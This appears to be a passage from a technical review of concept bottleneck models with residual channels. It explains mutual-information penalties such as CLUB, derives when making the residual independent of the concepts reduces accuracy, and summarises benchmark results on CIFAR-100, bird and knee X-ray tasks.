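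A single-layer label predictor cannot compute XOR from these inputs, but it can use other uncorrelated residuals. For the CIFAR-100 superclasses, suppose the residual consists of two numbers that place the 100 classes at equal distances around a circle, with every twentieth point belonging to the same superclass. The five members of each superclass then form a regular pentagon around the centre, so the average residual is the same for every superclass and all covariances between superclasses and residual are zero. But each point corresponds to one class, so the residual still contains all 4.32 bits of information about the superclass, and a single layer with one weight vector per class can identify the class from it.

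A label predictor that used only this residual would ignore the superclass. In the benchmark, CIFAR-100 accuracy under random superclasses was no lower with either linear method than the unprotected model's 59%, and similar encodings could help explain why. Because both methods can miss such encodings, Zabounidis and colleagues also tested a penalty on mutual information, which they developed further in 2026.

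## Removing all dependence: mutual-information penalties

A residual can be uncorrelated with every concept and still contain information about them, as the exclusive-or example showed. If the mutual information between the residual and the concepts is zero, no predictor can learn anything about the concepts from the residual. Penalizing mutual information therefore directly penalizes the dependence designers want to remove, but they have to estimate the mutual information.

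### Why mutual information has to be estimated

Mutual information is an average over the concept-residual pairs that occur in real images:

I(C;R) = E[ln p(r|c) − ln p(r)].

Here p(r|c) is the probability density of the residual among images with concepts c, and p(r) is its density among all images. With natural logarithms, mutual information is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. A network computes one residual per image but provides no formula for either density, and both densities change whenever training updates the weights.

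An older way to estimate mutual information is to sort the samples into bins and count them. With a residual of eight numbers and ten bins for each, there would be 100 million cells, almost all of them empty. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020) add in *CLUB* that such estimators are hard to differentiate, so they cannot easily supply the gradients that training needs.

Most neural-network estimators avoid both problems, but they give lower bounds on mutual information. A lower bound is useful for increasing dependence, because the true value must be at least as high, but it is a poor target for reducing dependence, because training can push the bound to zero while the true value stays high. Cheng and colleagues therefore proposed an upper bound that a network could minimise, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound (CLUB).

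### The algorithm

CLUB needs an auxiliary network, q(r|c), which receives the concepts and outputs a probability distribution for the residual. This is usually a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each residual unit. Each training iteration has five steps:

1. Run a batch of b images through the main model and record the concepts cᵢ and the residual rᵢ of each image.
2. Update q to increase the average of ln q(rᵢ|cᵢ), so that it predicts the residuals better from the concepts.
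3. Score the matched pairs, in which the concepts and the residual come from the same image, by the average of ln q(rᵢ|cᵢ).
4. Score the shuffled pairs, which combine the concepts of one image with the residual of another, by the average of ln q(rⱼ|cᵢ).
5. Use the matched score minus the shuffled score as the penalty, and update the main model, with q held fixed, to reduce it along with the other losses.

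Suppose the CIFAR-100 residual contains the superclass. Given "aquatic mammals", q then assigns a much higher probability to an otter's residual than to a rabbit's. The matched score is far above the shuffled score, so the penalty is large. If the residual contains only the position within the superclass, the superclass does not help q predict it, so the two scores are equal on average and the penalty is zero.

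Scoring every possible pair takes b² evaluations of q. Cheng and colleagues also propose a version that draws one random partner for each image, which takes only about 2b evaluations. Its estimates vary more from batch to batch but have the same average.

The two updates have to alternate because each change to the main model changes the relation that q has to fit. Adversarial removal also trains a second network against the main one, but that network usually predicts the concepts from the residual, whereas CLUB's auxiliary network predicts the residual from the concepts.

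### How far the bound lies above the truth

If q equals the true conditional density p(r|c), the penalty is

I_CLUB = E_matched[ln p(r|c)] − E_shuffled[ln p(r|c)].

Subtracting the mutual information leaves the average, over all residuals, of

ln p(r) − E_c[ln p(r|c)].

The density p(r) is the average of p(r|c) over the concepts. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of this average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Cheng and colleagues conclude that CLUB with the exact conditional is always an upper bound on the mutual information, and that it equals the mutual information only when the concepts and residual are independent, in which case both quantities are zero.

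A Gaussian example shows the size of the gap. Let one concept score c and one residual unit r be jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be ρ. Their mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). Given c, the residual has mean ρc and variance 1 − ρ², so

ln p(r|c) = constant − (r − ρc)² / (2(1 − ρ²)).

The average of (r − ρc)² is 1 − ρ² for matched pairs and 1 + ρ² for shuffled ones. The difference between the scores is therefore

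I_CLUB = ((1 + ρ²) − (1 − ρ²)) / (2(1 − ρ²)) = ρ² / (1 − ρ²).

| Correlation ρ | Mutual information (nats) | CLUB with the exact conditional (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.144 | 0.333 |
| 0.8 | 0.511 | 1.778 |
| 0.9 | 0.830 | 4.263 |
| 0.99 | 1.959 | 49.25 |

For weak correlations, CLUB is about twice the mutual information, and the ratio grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. If the residual holds exactly the superclass, a shuffled pair such as "aquatic mammals" with the residual for "small mammals" has a true conditional probability of zero, so the exact bound is infinite even though the mutual information is only 4.32 bits.

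The difference between the CLUB value and the mutual information matters mainly when some dependence remains, because the two reach zero together. A large CLUB value doesn't show how many bits the residual shares with the concepts, and with a fixed weight, CLUB penalizes strong dependence much more heavily than a penalty on the mutual information would.

### When the auxiliary network fits poorly

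In practice q only approximates the true conditional, so the penalty is not automatically an upper bound on the mutual information. Cheng and colleagues prove that it remains one exactly when the joint distribution implied by q is at least as close, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the distribution of real pairs as to that of shuffled pairs. They also show that if q is within a small divergence ε of the true conditional, the penalty either is still an upper bound or differs from the mutual information by less than ε.

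Suppose q in the Gaussian example predicts a mean of a·c and a variance of s². The penalty becomes aρ/s². At ρ = 0.5, the correct values are a = 0.5 and s² = 0.75, which give 0.333 as before. Early in training, the network might have a slope a of only 0.1, for which the best variance is 0.91. The penalty would then be 0.055, well below the true mutual information of 0.144. The penalty is always zero when the concept and the residual are independent, but a slope of zero also makes it zero, however strongly they depend on each other.

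A well-fitted q can also become inaccurate when the main model changes. Suppose q has learned the correct slope of 0.5, and an update to the main model then overshoots to a correlation of −0.5. The penalty falls to −0.333 although the dependence is as strong as before, so the main model has a lower loss until q learns the new slope.

The same formula shows a weakness in the gradient. Scaling down the residual doesn't change its mutual information with the concepts, because the smaller numbers carry the same information. But in this example, halving the residual halves the penalty until q adapts and the penalty returns to its former value. Some of the gradient may therefore go toward shrinking the residual instead of separating it from the concepts.

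The form of q also limits what the penalty can detect. A q that could fit only a straight line with constant variance would miss the exclusive-or residual, as the linear methods do, but a network with several layers can represent it. The usual Gaussian still treats the residual units as independent given the concepts, so it can miss information carried by how the units vary together. For example, two residual units might each be 1 or −1 with equal probability, with the same sign when a concept is present and opposite signs when it is absent. Each unit has mean 0 and variance 1 in both cases, so the best Gaussian of this kind is the same with and without the concept, and the penalty is zero, even though the product of the two units completely determines the concept. A more flexible q, such as one that also predicts correlations between units, would detect this dependence.

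Cheng and colleagues tested their estimator on pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian vectors whose true mutual information ranged from 2 to 10 nats. CLUB had the lowest bias of the estimators they compared, even though its exact bound is loose. When the mutual information is 10 nats, the formula above gives a bound of 34.4. The lower-bound estimators could be wrong by at most about 10 nats if their values lay between zero and the truth, so CLUB's estimates must have been far below 34.4. Its auxiliary network, with one hidden layer of 15 units, evidently led it to underestimate the bound, which partly offset the bound's overestimate of the dependence. There is no reason to expect these errors to offset each other for every residual.

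Their evidence for CLUB as a training penalty is more direct. In one experiment, they trained a digit classifier on labelled black-and-white images and applied it to unlabelled digits on coloured backgrounds. One part of the network encoded the image's content and another its source, and a penalty reduced the mutual information between them, similar to separating concepts from a residual. Accuracy on the coloured digits was 59.9% without adaptation, 83% to 88% with three lower-bound estimators as penalties, and 94.6% with the sampled version of CLUB. Two other upper bounds reached only about 76%, so being an upper bound was not enough. These accuracies show how well the classifier transferred, but not how much dependence remained.

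### First use with concepts and a residual

In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) applied CLUB to agents that learn by trial and error. The concepts were the agents' beliefs about their surroundings. In a simulated game, two "good" agents and one adversary moved around two landmarks, one of which was the target. The good agents received a higher reward when one of them was near the target and the adversary was far from it. No agent was told which landmark was the target, and the adversary had to infer it from the others' movements. Each agent predicted which landmark was the target and how much each agent's distance counted towards the reward.

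These beliefs might not suffice for choosing an action, so the agents also had a residual. The training loss was

L = α L_action + β L_belief + γ L_CLUB,

where L_action trains the choice of actions, L_belief compares the beliefs with the truth, and γ sets the strength of the CLUB penalty. Only L_belief updated the network that predicted the beliefs. The rewards therefore could not distort the beliefs, and the penalty had to work by changing the residual. Oguntola and colleagues preferred CLUB to whitening because it does not force the beliefs to be uncorrelated with one another or restrict the relations among the residual units.

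The good agents' average reward was 1.89 with no beliefs and 2.21 when all agents had beliefs. It rose to 2.76 when the good agents were also rewarded for predicting one another's and the adversary's beliefs, which was the main idea of the study. These are preliminary results from one simple game, averaged over five random seeds. They do not isolate the penalty's effect, because the agents with beliefs had a belief layer and a residual as well as the penalty, and the agents without beliefs had none of these. Oguntola and colleagues also did not test whether correcting beliefs during play changed the agents' actions accordingly, and they left a comparison with whitening and plain bottlenecks to future work.

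### The penalty in image classifiers

Zabounidis and colleagues, whose group includes Oguntola, applied the same estimator to image classification in their 2023 benchmark. The auxiliary network again predicts the residual from the concepts, and the main model minimises the difference between matched and shuffled scores. The main change is that semi-independent training gives the label predictor the annotated concepts, whereas Oguntola and colleagues' agents chose actions from predicted beliefs.

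With a penalty weight of zero, the model is an ordinary residual model. At a very high weight, the network can satisfy the penalty by making the residual constant, since a constant is independent of everything, and the model becomes a plain bottleneck. Task accuracy alone is a poor guide for choosing a weight between these extremes, because it doesn't show whether the residual copies the concepts. A designer could compare weights by measuring both accuracy and the effect of random concept interventions on held-out images. Oguntola and colleagues report rewards for their best hyperparameter setting, but the setting with the highest reward may not be the one that best separates beliefs from the residual.

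The 2023 benchmark compared whitening, the cross-covariance penalty and CLUB as separate remedies. In 2026, Zabounidis and colleagues grouped models designed to reduce the overlap between concepts and residual into a general class, Disentangled Concept-Residual Models (D-CRMs), and proposed one that minimises mutual information. They added datasets of celebrity portraits and animal photographs to the earlier ones. They report that the method makes the label depend on the concepts again and makes interventions more robust, without loss of accuracy.

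### Penalties on the concepts themselves

Other researchers use mutual information to limit what the concept scores contain. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise I(X;C), the information that the concept scores hold about the input. One version of their loss is

L = label loss + concept loss + β I(X;C),

apart from a constant. The first two terms keep the scores useful for predicting labels and faithful to their annotations, while the third discourages them from carrying anything else. This addresses hidden codes in the scores, such as the one in "fur" and "tail".

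The penalty term I(X;C) should stay above zero, because at zero the concept scores would be the same for every image or would vary at random. Accurate superclass predictions on CIFAR-100 need at least 4.32 bits of information about the image. By contrast, I(C;R) can ideally fall to zero without harming the concept predictions.

Galliamov and colleagues' models have no residual. If a designer added one, it could copy every concept without changing I(X;C), because that term depends only on the input and the concept scores. Tighter limits on the scores might even encourage copying, since the residual could carry any label information the scores lose.

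Galliamov and colleagues' results are more mixed than their claim that the penalty consistently improves existing models. On the bird dataset, the accuracy of a jointly trained bottleneck with probabilities as concept scores rose from 70.8% to about 72.7%. On a set of everyday objects, the accuracy of the same kind of model rose from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%. On animal photographs, most changes were within one percentage point, and several were negative.

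### A residual that responds to corrections

Some designers do not want full independence. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that a residual should be neither independent of the concepts nor redundant with them. Its model represents the concept scores and the residual as one joint Gaussian, whose mean and covariance depend on the image. When a user corrects a concept, the model also changes the expected residual. For one concept and one residual unit, the change is

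(covariance / variance of the concept score) × (corrected score − predicted score).

Suppose the concept is "fur", the residual detects scales, both have variance 1, and their covariance is −0.5. If the correction raises the fur score by 2, the expected value for scales falls by 1. If the covariance were zero, the residual would not change, and the label predictor would receive the corrected fur score and an outdated estimate of scales.

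The covariance in the joint Gaussian describes how the model's uncertainties about fur and scales are linked within a single image, while CLUB measures how concepts and residuals vary together across the whole dataset, so modeling this covariance is not simply the opposite of applying a CLUB penalty. In principle, a residual could depend little on the concepts across the dataset and still respond to corrections through the covariance within an image. But when the missing concept is correlated with the annotated ones, as scales are with fur, a penalty that removes all dependence also prevents the residual from representing the missing concept faithfully.

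## When independence should cost accuracy, and when it should not

Zabounidis and colleagues expect decorrelation to reduce accuracy when the concepts are too poor to be useful, because a residual that has to stay unrelated to them can represent less. Accuracy falls only if independence removes information about the label from the residual and the label predictor can't get that information from the concepts. Whether both happen depends on why the concepts are weak, which could be because some are missing, the annotations are noisy, or the concept predictor makes mistakes. The derivations and worked examples below are original except where a source is cited.

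### Missing concepts

If the residual R is independent of the concepts C, the chain rule limits what it can reveal about the label Y:

I(R;Y) ≤ I(R;C,Y) = I(R;Y|C) ≤ H(Y|C).

The residual can therefore contain at most as much information about the label as the concepts leave undetermined. In the CIFAR-100 example, the position within the superclass reaches this limit and, together with the concepts, determines the label, so an incomplete concept set does not reduce accuracy there.

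The label predictor can also be as simple as a single linear layer. Let r be the position, from 1 to 5. The layer gives the class in position j of each superclass a score of 2jr − j², plus 100 if the class belongs to the superclass in the concept channel. The extra 100 rules out the other 95 classes, and among the remaining five the score is highest where j equals r.

CIFAR-100 is a convenient case because every superclass has five equally common classes. The functional representation lemma, a result from information theory, covers the general case. Li and El Gamal (2017), in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems*, state it for any pair of random variables. Applied to concepts C and labels Y, it guarantees that there is a variable Z that is independent of C and, together with C, determines Y. *Information Spectrum Converse for Minimum Entropy Couplings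 and Functional Representations* (2023) writes these requirements as I(C;Z) = 0 and H(Y|C,Z) = 0.

Li and El Gamal prove the lemma with an explicit construction. For every label y, they draw a random number Z_y from an exponential distribution, independently of the concepts. Then, given concepts c, they choose the label with the smallest Z_y / p(y|c). A likely label tends to have a small ratio because its denominator is large, and each label is chosen with probability exactly p(y|c). Computing a residual goes in the opposite direction. The image's label is already fixed, and the model has to find numbers Z_y that would have led to that label. Several sets of numbers may qualify, in which case the model has to choose among them at random.

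Suppose there are two groups of animals, big cats (lion and tiger) and bears (brown, black and polar), and all five classes are equally common. The concept is the group. A plain position number is no longer independent of it, because only bears can be third. The following residual is independent:

| Residual | Probability in either group | Class if the group is big cats | Class if the group is bears |
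|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | lion | brown bear |
| 2 | 1/6 | lion | black bear |
| 3 | 1/6 | tiger | black bear |
| 4 | 1/3 | tiger | polar bear |

For a brown bear the residual is always 1. For a lion it has to be 1 in two thirds of cases and 2 in the rest, and for a black bear it has to be 2 or 3 with equal probability. The residual then has an entropy of 1.92 bits, although only 1.35 bits of uncertainty about the label remain once the group is known. The difference comes from choosing some residuals at random.

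In this example, a residual that depends only on the class, with no randomness, cannot be both useful and independent of the concepts. Each of its values must have a probability of 0, 1/2 or 1 among big cats, and of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 among bears. The two distributions can match only if one value has probability 1, which makes the residual constant. Accuracy then falls from 100% to 40%, because the model can do no better than predict one class per group.

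An ordinary network has no source of randomness, but it could instead use image details unrelated to the class, such as the exact brightness of the background. Training might not find this solution. With a moderate penalty, the network might instead learn the plain position number, which leaks only 0.17 bits about the group and loses no accuracy. The loss of accuracy in this example therefore comes from requiring exact independence.

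Missing concepts that correlate with the annotated ones need not reduce accuracy either. Return to "fur" (c) and the unannotated "scales" (s), and suppose both are jointly Gaussian scores with variance 1 and a correlation of −0.5. An independent residual can't equal s, but it can be

r = s + 0.5c.

The residual r = s + 0.5c has covariance −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 with the fur score c, so the two are independent if they are jointly Gaussian. The label predictor recovers the scales score as s = r − 0.5c, which loses no information as long as c is correct. But if the fur score is too high by 2, the recovered scales score is too low by 1. Making the residual independent means that the label predictor needs the concepts to interpret it, so a mistake in a concept also causes errors in information that the concept doesn't describe.

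These examples are consistent with Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that accurate models often need some leakage when concepts are missing, because his wider definition of leakage includes the position within the superclass. In his experiments, bottlenecks that limit task leakage lost more accuracy than others as he removed bird attributes. Those models had no residual to replace the missing attributes.

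### Noisy annotations

Noise in the annotations can make independence expensive. Let the label be a fair bit that the image shows clearly. There is one concept, and its annotation matches the label 70% of the time, with errors that have nothing to do with the image. A residual computed from the image can then relate to the annotation only through the label, so

P(C=1|R) = 0.7·P(Y=1|R) + 0.3·P(Y=0|R) = 0.3 + 0.4·P(Y=1|R).

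If R is independent of C, the left-hand side is always 0.5. P(Y=1|R) must then also be 0.5 for every value of the residual, so the residual carries no information about the label. Given the annotated concept, the label predictor can do no better than copy it, so accuracy is at most 70%. Without the independence requirement, the residual could hold the label itself and accuracy would be 100%.

This does not contradict the functional representation lemma, which guarantees a variable that is independent of the concepts and, together with them, determines the label. Here that variable is a flag for whether the annotation is wrong, and the label equals the annotation, reversed whenever the flag is set. But the residual is computed from the image, which contains no trace of the annotator's mistakes, so it cannot recover the flag. The lemma helps only when the image determines the concepts, as it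 does when annotations are accurate but incomplete.

By the same formula, a residual is independent of the noisy annotation exactly when it is independent of the true concept, which here is the label. Independence is therefore no stricter a requirement with noisy annotations than with clean ones, and in both cases the residual contains no information about the label. With clean annotations, the concept channel would contain all of that information. Noise reduces accuracy because the concept channel loses some of it and an independent residual cannot replace it.

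The cases in the next table differ in how closely the annotation matches the label. The last column applies when the training loss is the label's cross-entropy plus γ times the exact mutual information I(C;R), with both in the same units.

| Annotation matches the label | Best accuracy with an exactly independent residual | Leakage if the residual holds the label (bits) | Weight γ above which training removes the label from the residual |
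|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.12 | 7.4 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.03 | 33 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.00 | none |

At 70%, a residual that holds the label brings the label loss to zero but adds a penalty of 0.12γ. An empty residual avoids the penalty but leaves a label loss of 0.88 bits. The two totals are equal at γ = 7.4, and no residual that holds only part of the label gives a lower total than both.

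An annotation that matches the label half the time is independent of the label, so the residual can hold the label in full and accuracy returns to 100%. Completely uninformative concepts therefore do not restrict the residual, contrary to what Zabounidis and colleagues' reasoning suggests. Exact independence lowers accuracy most when the concepts are only slightly informative. But the penalty for dependence is then so small that training would enforce independence only if the penalty had a very high weight. With realistic weights, the largest accuracy losses should occur at intermediate levels of noise. The bird attributes without majority voting are noisy in roughly this way, and the mutual-information penalty lowered accuracy by three percentage points when they were used.

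So far the label predictor has received the annotated concept. In normal use it receives a predicted one, which can be more informative about the label than the annotation is. An ideal concept predictor trained on annotations that match the label 70% of the time gives a score of 0.7 to every image with label 1 and 0.3 to every image with label 0. If the model rounds these scores to ones and zeros, the predicted concept equals the label, so accuracy is 100% and independence does not reduce it. Replacing the predicted concept with its annotation would then lower accuracy to 70%. Similarly, the plain bird bottleneck was less accurate with single-image annotations than with its own predictions.

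The averaging works less well when the errors are one-sided. If annotators miss a bone spur in 60% of the X-rays that show one but never report one that isn't there, the ideal score is 0.4 with a spur and 0 without. Rounding turns both into 0, so the concept channel carries no information about the spur, and an independent residual can't provide it either.

Limited training data also prevent the noise from averaging out fully. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) added noise to the training annotations of models that predict from concepts. With 30% noise, accuracy dropped by 9.4% on animal photographs and by 51% on the bird dataset, where 10% noise caused a drop of 16.6%. Noise in the concepts alone lowered accuracy almost as much as noise in both concepts and labels. A residual could restore the lost accuracy by duplicating what the concepts should have contained, but a penalty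 for dependence discourages that duplication.

Fairness research has dealt with a similar problem, where a classifier must treat groups equally but the records of group membership are unreliable. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) shows that in many settings a designer can estimate the noise rate, adjust the tolerance of the fairness constraint, and then proceed as if the records were clean. The adjustment also matters for leakage, because measurements based on noisy annotations understate the dependence. In the 70% example, P(C=1|R) varies only 0.4 times as much as the corresponding probability for the true concept. But correcting the measurement would not restore the lost accuracy.

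### Wrong concept predictions

Even with a complete concept set and clean annotations, the concept predictor may make mistakes on new images. Suppose the label is whether a knee has a bone spur, and the predicted concept is right on 80% of test images. The residual contains three units with identical copies of this concept, which are right on 90%.

In semi-independent training, the label predictor receives the annotated concept. If the three copies in the residual match the concept on every training image, the label loss doesn't favour the concept over the copies. A linear label predictor that starts with all weights at zero then gives all four inputs equal weight, so the copies determine the prediction on test images where they disagree with the concept. Accuracy is 90%. An independent residual contains no copies, and accuracy falls to 80%.

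The result reverses when a user corrects the concept on every image. The model with the independent residual then reaches 100%, while the other stays at 90% because the copies of the concept in its residual also override the user's corrections. This overriding explains both the ten points that independence loses without corrections and the ten it gains with them. Better training of the concept predictor might avoid the loss altogether, since the evidence that makes the copies more accurate is in the image and the predictor could use it too.

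An independent residual could in principle also help with wrong concepts by containing an error flag that equals 1 when the predicted concept is wrong and 0 otherwise. If bone spurs are present in half of the images and the predictor is wrong equally often with and without them, the flag is independent of the true concept and of the predicted concept. The label predictor could then reverse every flagged concept and reach 100% accuracy.

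If only 10% of knees have a spur and 20% of predictions are wrong whether or not a spur is present, the flag is still independent of the true concept but not of the predicted one. Predictions of a spur are wrong 69% of the time, while predictions of no spur are wrong only 3% of the time. A penalty would therefore suppress the flag if it were computed from predicted concepts, but not if it were computed from annotated ones.

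A perfect flag is unrealistic, because a network that could detect every mistake could also have avoided it. A weaker flag, such as a signal that the X-ray is blurred, is more plausible. But a label predictor trained on annotated concepts would not learn to use either one. The annotated concepts are always correct during training, whatever the flag's value, so the flag doesn't reduce the label loss and training doesn't push the residual to encode it.

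Training on predicted concepts changes this. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) round the concepts to 0 or 1 before giving them to the label predictor, partly so that the label predictor can adapt to the concept predictor's mistakes. They also block the label gradient from reaching the concepts. Under this kind of training, an error flag would be useful but would interfere with interventions. If a user corrects a flagged concept and the residual stays fixed, the flag remains and the label predictor reverses the correct value. In the bone-spur example, correcting all concepts would lower accuracy from 100% to 80%.

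For any concept error rate between 0 and one half, Verghese and colleagues construct a case in which replacing the predicted concept with the true one, while keeping the residual fixed, increases the expected squared error by as much as they like. In their construction, the correction moves the prediction error elsewhere instead of removing it. Independence between concepts and residual doesn't guarantee safe corrections, because the error flag is independent of the concepts and still turns correct values into wrong answers.

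### A label predictor that is too simple

Accuracy can also fall when the concepts are complete, clean and correctly predicted. Suppose the label is the exclusive-or of two independent concepts, each present in half of the images. A linear label predictor can get at most three of the four combinations right, so its accuracy is at most 75%. It reaches 75% if, for example, it predicts 1 whenever at least one concept is present.

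An independent residual can't raise this limit. The concepts determine the label, so a residual independent of the two concepts jointly is also independent of the label. For any fixed value of the residual, the label predictor is still a linear function of the two concepts, so it classifies at most three of the four combinations correctly. Averaging over the values of the residual therefore can't bring the accuracy above 75%.

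A residual that duplicates concept information makes the task easy. If it contains r = c₁c₂, which is 1 only when both concepts are present, then c₁ + c₂ − 2r equals the label in all four cases. Debot and Marra use a similar example, in which the residual holds "only the first concept" and "only the second concept", and claim more generally that disentanglement harms models with limited label predictors. A designer can remove the restriction by giving the label predictor another layer, but this makes the step from concepts to label less transparent.

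Whitening and the cross-covariance penalty allow the residual to be c₁ XOR c₂, which a linear label predictor can copy. On such a task, these weaker methods would keep accuracy high because they fail to detect the residual's dependence on the concepts.

This mechanism probably had little effect in the benchmark of Zabounidis and colleagues. Their label predictors had one layer for CIFAR-100 and the bird images and three for the knee X-rays. One layer is enough to combine a superclass with a position. The plain bird bottleneck reached 99% with correct majority-voted attributes, and the knee bottleneck reached 96%, so their label predictors could already extract nearly everything from the concepts.

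### Results on correlated attributes

Two results from neighbouring fields seem to show that independence must reduce accuracy whenever the attributes are correlated. Both concern models that predict from one representation at a time.

In *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) study networks that divide their internal representation into parts and predict one attribute from each. They prove that if two attributes are dependent and their parts are independent, at least one part can't contain all the information about its attribute. In a linear example with two noisy attributes and a correlation of 0.8, ordinary regression explained 91.9% of the variance, and requiring the parts to be independent reduced this to 69.8%.

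The loss in this example comes from predicting each attribute from its own part. Funke and colleagues make the parts independent by whitening the data and rotating the result. Both operations are reversible, so a predictor with access to both parts could undo them and explain 91.9% again. A residual model's label predictor has this access, which is how it could recover "scales" from the residual and "fur".

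Funke and colleagues recommend conditional independence instead. They require the two parts to be independent among examples that have the same value of the first attribute, and likewise for the second. The parts can then reflect a real correlation between the attributes but share no information beyond it. To enforce this, they group images by an attribute's value, shuffle one part among the images in a group, and train a second network to distinguish shuffled combinations from real ones, while the main network learns to make them indistinguishable.

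In the linear example, the conditional version explained 90.9% of the variance whether or not the correlation was present in the test data, while ordinary regression fell to 87.6% when it was absent. In another experiment, classifiers were trained on celebrity portraits in which most men smiled and most women did not. The ordinary classifier misclassified 49% of the rare non-smiling men, compared with 25% for the conditional one.

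Their method doesn't carry over easily to residuals, because it needs annotations for both attributes, and the missing concept has none. Conditioning only on the annotated concepts would let the residual copy them, since a copy doesn't vary among images that share the same concepts. Conditioning on the label would keep accuracy at 100% in the 70% example, because a residual that holds the label is independent of the annotation once the label is known, and so incurs no penalty. But where the label determines the concepts, as with CIFAR-100 superclasses and majority-voted bird attributes, the concepts don't vary among images with the same label. I(C;R|Y) is then zero for every residual, so the penalty can't prevent the residual from copying the concepts.

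The other result comes from fairness research. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, consider a classifier whose prediction has to be independent of a group attribute A. For a binary label and two groups, they prove that

error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ |P(Y=1|A=0) − P(Y=1|A=1)|.

For example, if 70% of one group and 30% of the other have label 1, the two error rates must add up to at least 40%.

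When A is a concept, the bound applies to a prediction made only from a residual that is independent of that concept. It doesn't apply to the complete model, because the label predictor also receives the concept and can use it in its prediction. For instance, if the label equals the concept, the right-hand side of the bound is 1, but a model that copies the concept makes no errors.

The bound does apply during a random concept intervention on a model with an independent residual, because neither the swapped concept nor the residual contains information about the true concept. If the label equals the concept, the two error rates then add up to at least 1, which is no better than guessing.

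### Inexact estimates and excessive weights

Even where an independent residual could preserve accuracy, the penalty may prevent training from finding it, partly because every batch contains chance correlations. Suppose each of 112 concepts is independent of each of 64 residual units, and all have variance 1. In a batch of 64 images, each squared covariance still averages about 1/64, so the cross-covariance penalty averages about 112. There is no real dependence to remove, so training can lower the penalty only by shrinking the residual. CLUB can have a similar problem, because its auxiliary network may fit chance patterns in a batch and then score that batch's matched pairs too highly.

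Estimates of the dependence between concepts and residual can also be too low, in which case the residual keeps some of its concept information and accuracy falls less. A small drop in accuracy may therefore mean either that independence has little effect on accuracy or that the penalty did not achieve independence.

Giving a penalty too much weight can reduce accuracy with almost no benefit. Zhao and Gordon trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, with an adversarial penalty on features that revealed gender. The table shows the effect of the penalty's weight. The gap is the difference between men and women in how often the network predicted a high income.

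| Penalty weight | Error rate | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 15.7% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

Raising the weight to 5 removed most of the gap and increased the error rate by 0.9 percentage points. Raising it further to 50 added another 3.5 points of error but reduced the gap by only another 0.4 points. These results come from a classifier without a separate concept channel, so we can't use them to predict how much accuracy a residual model would lose. They do show that a study that tests only one high weight could greatly overstate the accuracy lost by reducing dependence.

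## The measured cost on image and medical benchmarks

In their 2023 benchmark, Zabounidis and colleagues tested how whitening, the cross-covariance penalty and the mutual-information penalty affect accuracy and leakage on photographs and knee X-rays. Whitening and the cross-covariance penalty, which are both linear, changed task accuracy by at most one percentage point but often removed little leakage. The mutual-information penalty removed far more leakage on three of the four tasks and lowered task accuracy by zero to five points. In 2026 the same group reported that a penalty of this kind does not reduce accuracy.

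### Four tasks and five models

The tasks differ in whether the concepts suffice for the label and in how reliable the annotations are.

| Task | Concepts | Label | State of the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 20 superclasses | 100 classes | Clean but incomplete |
| Raw birds | Attributes as annotated for each photograph | 200 species | Noisy |
| Voted birds | The same attributes after a majority vote within each species | 200 species | Complete |
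| Knees | Ten graded findings, such as bone spurs, joint space narrowing and calcification | Arthritis grade, four levels | Complete |

The knee task uses 36,369 X-ray records from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people at risk of the disease.

Every model starts from a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its last layer splits into a concept layer and a residual layer, and both feed the label predictor. Zabounidis and colleagues trained a bottleneck without a residual, a residual model without protection against leakage, and one residual model for each of the three methods. They used semi-independent training, residual sizes in powers of two up to 64, and three random seeds.

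The shared network complicates comparisons with the plain bottleneck. In a residual model, the label loss reaches the shared network through the residual, so the image features are trained on labels as well as concepts, rather than on concepts alone as in the plain bottleneck. A residual model might therefore predict the concepts more accurately, but the main text doesn't report concept accuracies.

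### The results

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three seeds. The last three columns are the three interventions.

| Task and model | Task accuracy | Correct concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100: plain bottleneck | 11 | 20 | 1 | – |
| CIFAR-100: plain residual | 60 | 72 | 59 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100: cross-covariance | 60 | 73 | 59 | 2 |
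| CIFAR-100: whitening | 60 | 68 | 59 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100: mutual information | 60 | 83 | 8 | 11 |
| Raw birds: plain bottleneck | 47 | 37 | 2 | – |
| Raw birds: plain residual | 76 | 77 | 74 | 2 |
| Raw birds: cross-covariance | 76 | 77 | 72 | 2 |
| Raw birds: whitening | 77 | 79 | 74 | 2 |
| Raw birds: mutual information | 73 | 75 | 54 | 5 |
| Voted birds: plain bottleneck | 75 | 99 | 2 | – |
| Voted birds: plain residual | 79 | 93 | 75 | 4 |
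| Voted birds: cross-covariance | 79 | 94 | 61 | 16 |
| Voted birds: whitening | 79 | 96 | 60 | 22 |
| Voted birds: mutual information | 76 | 96 | 19 | 44 |
| Knees: plain bottleneck | 69 | 96 | 39 | – |
| Knees: plain residual | 72 | 78 | 67 | 46 |
| Knees: cross-covariance | 72 | 82 | 56 | 57 |
| Knees: whitening | 71 | 90 | 38 | 56 |
| Knees: mutual information | 67 | 94 | 40 | 66 |

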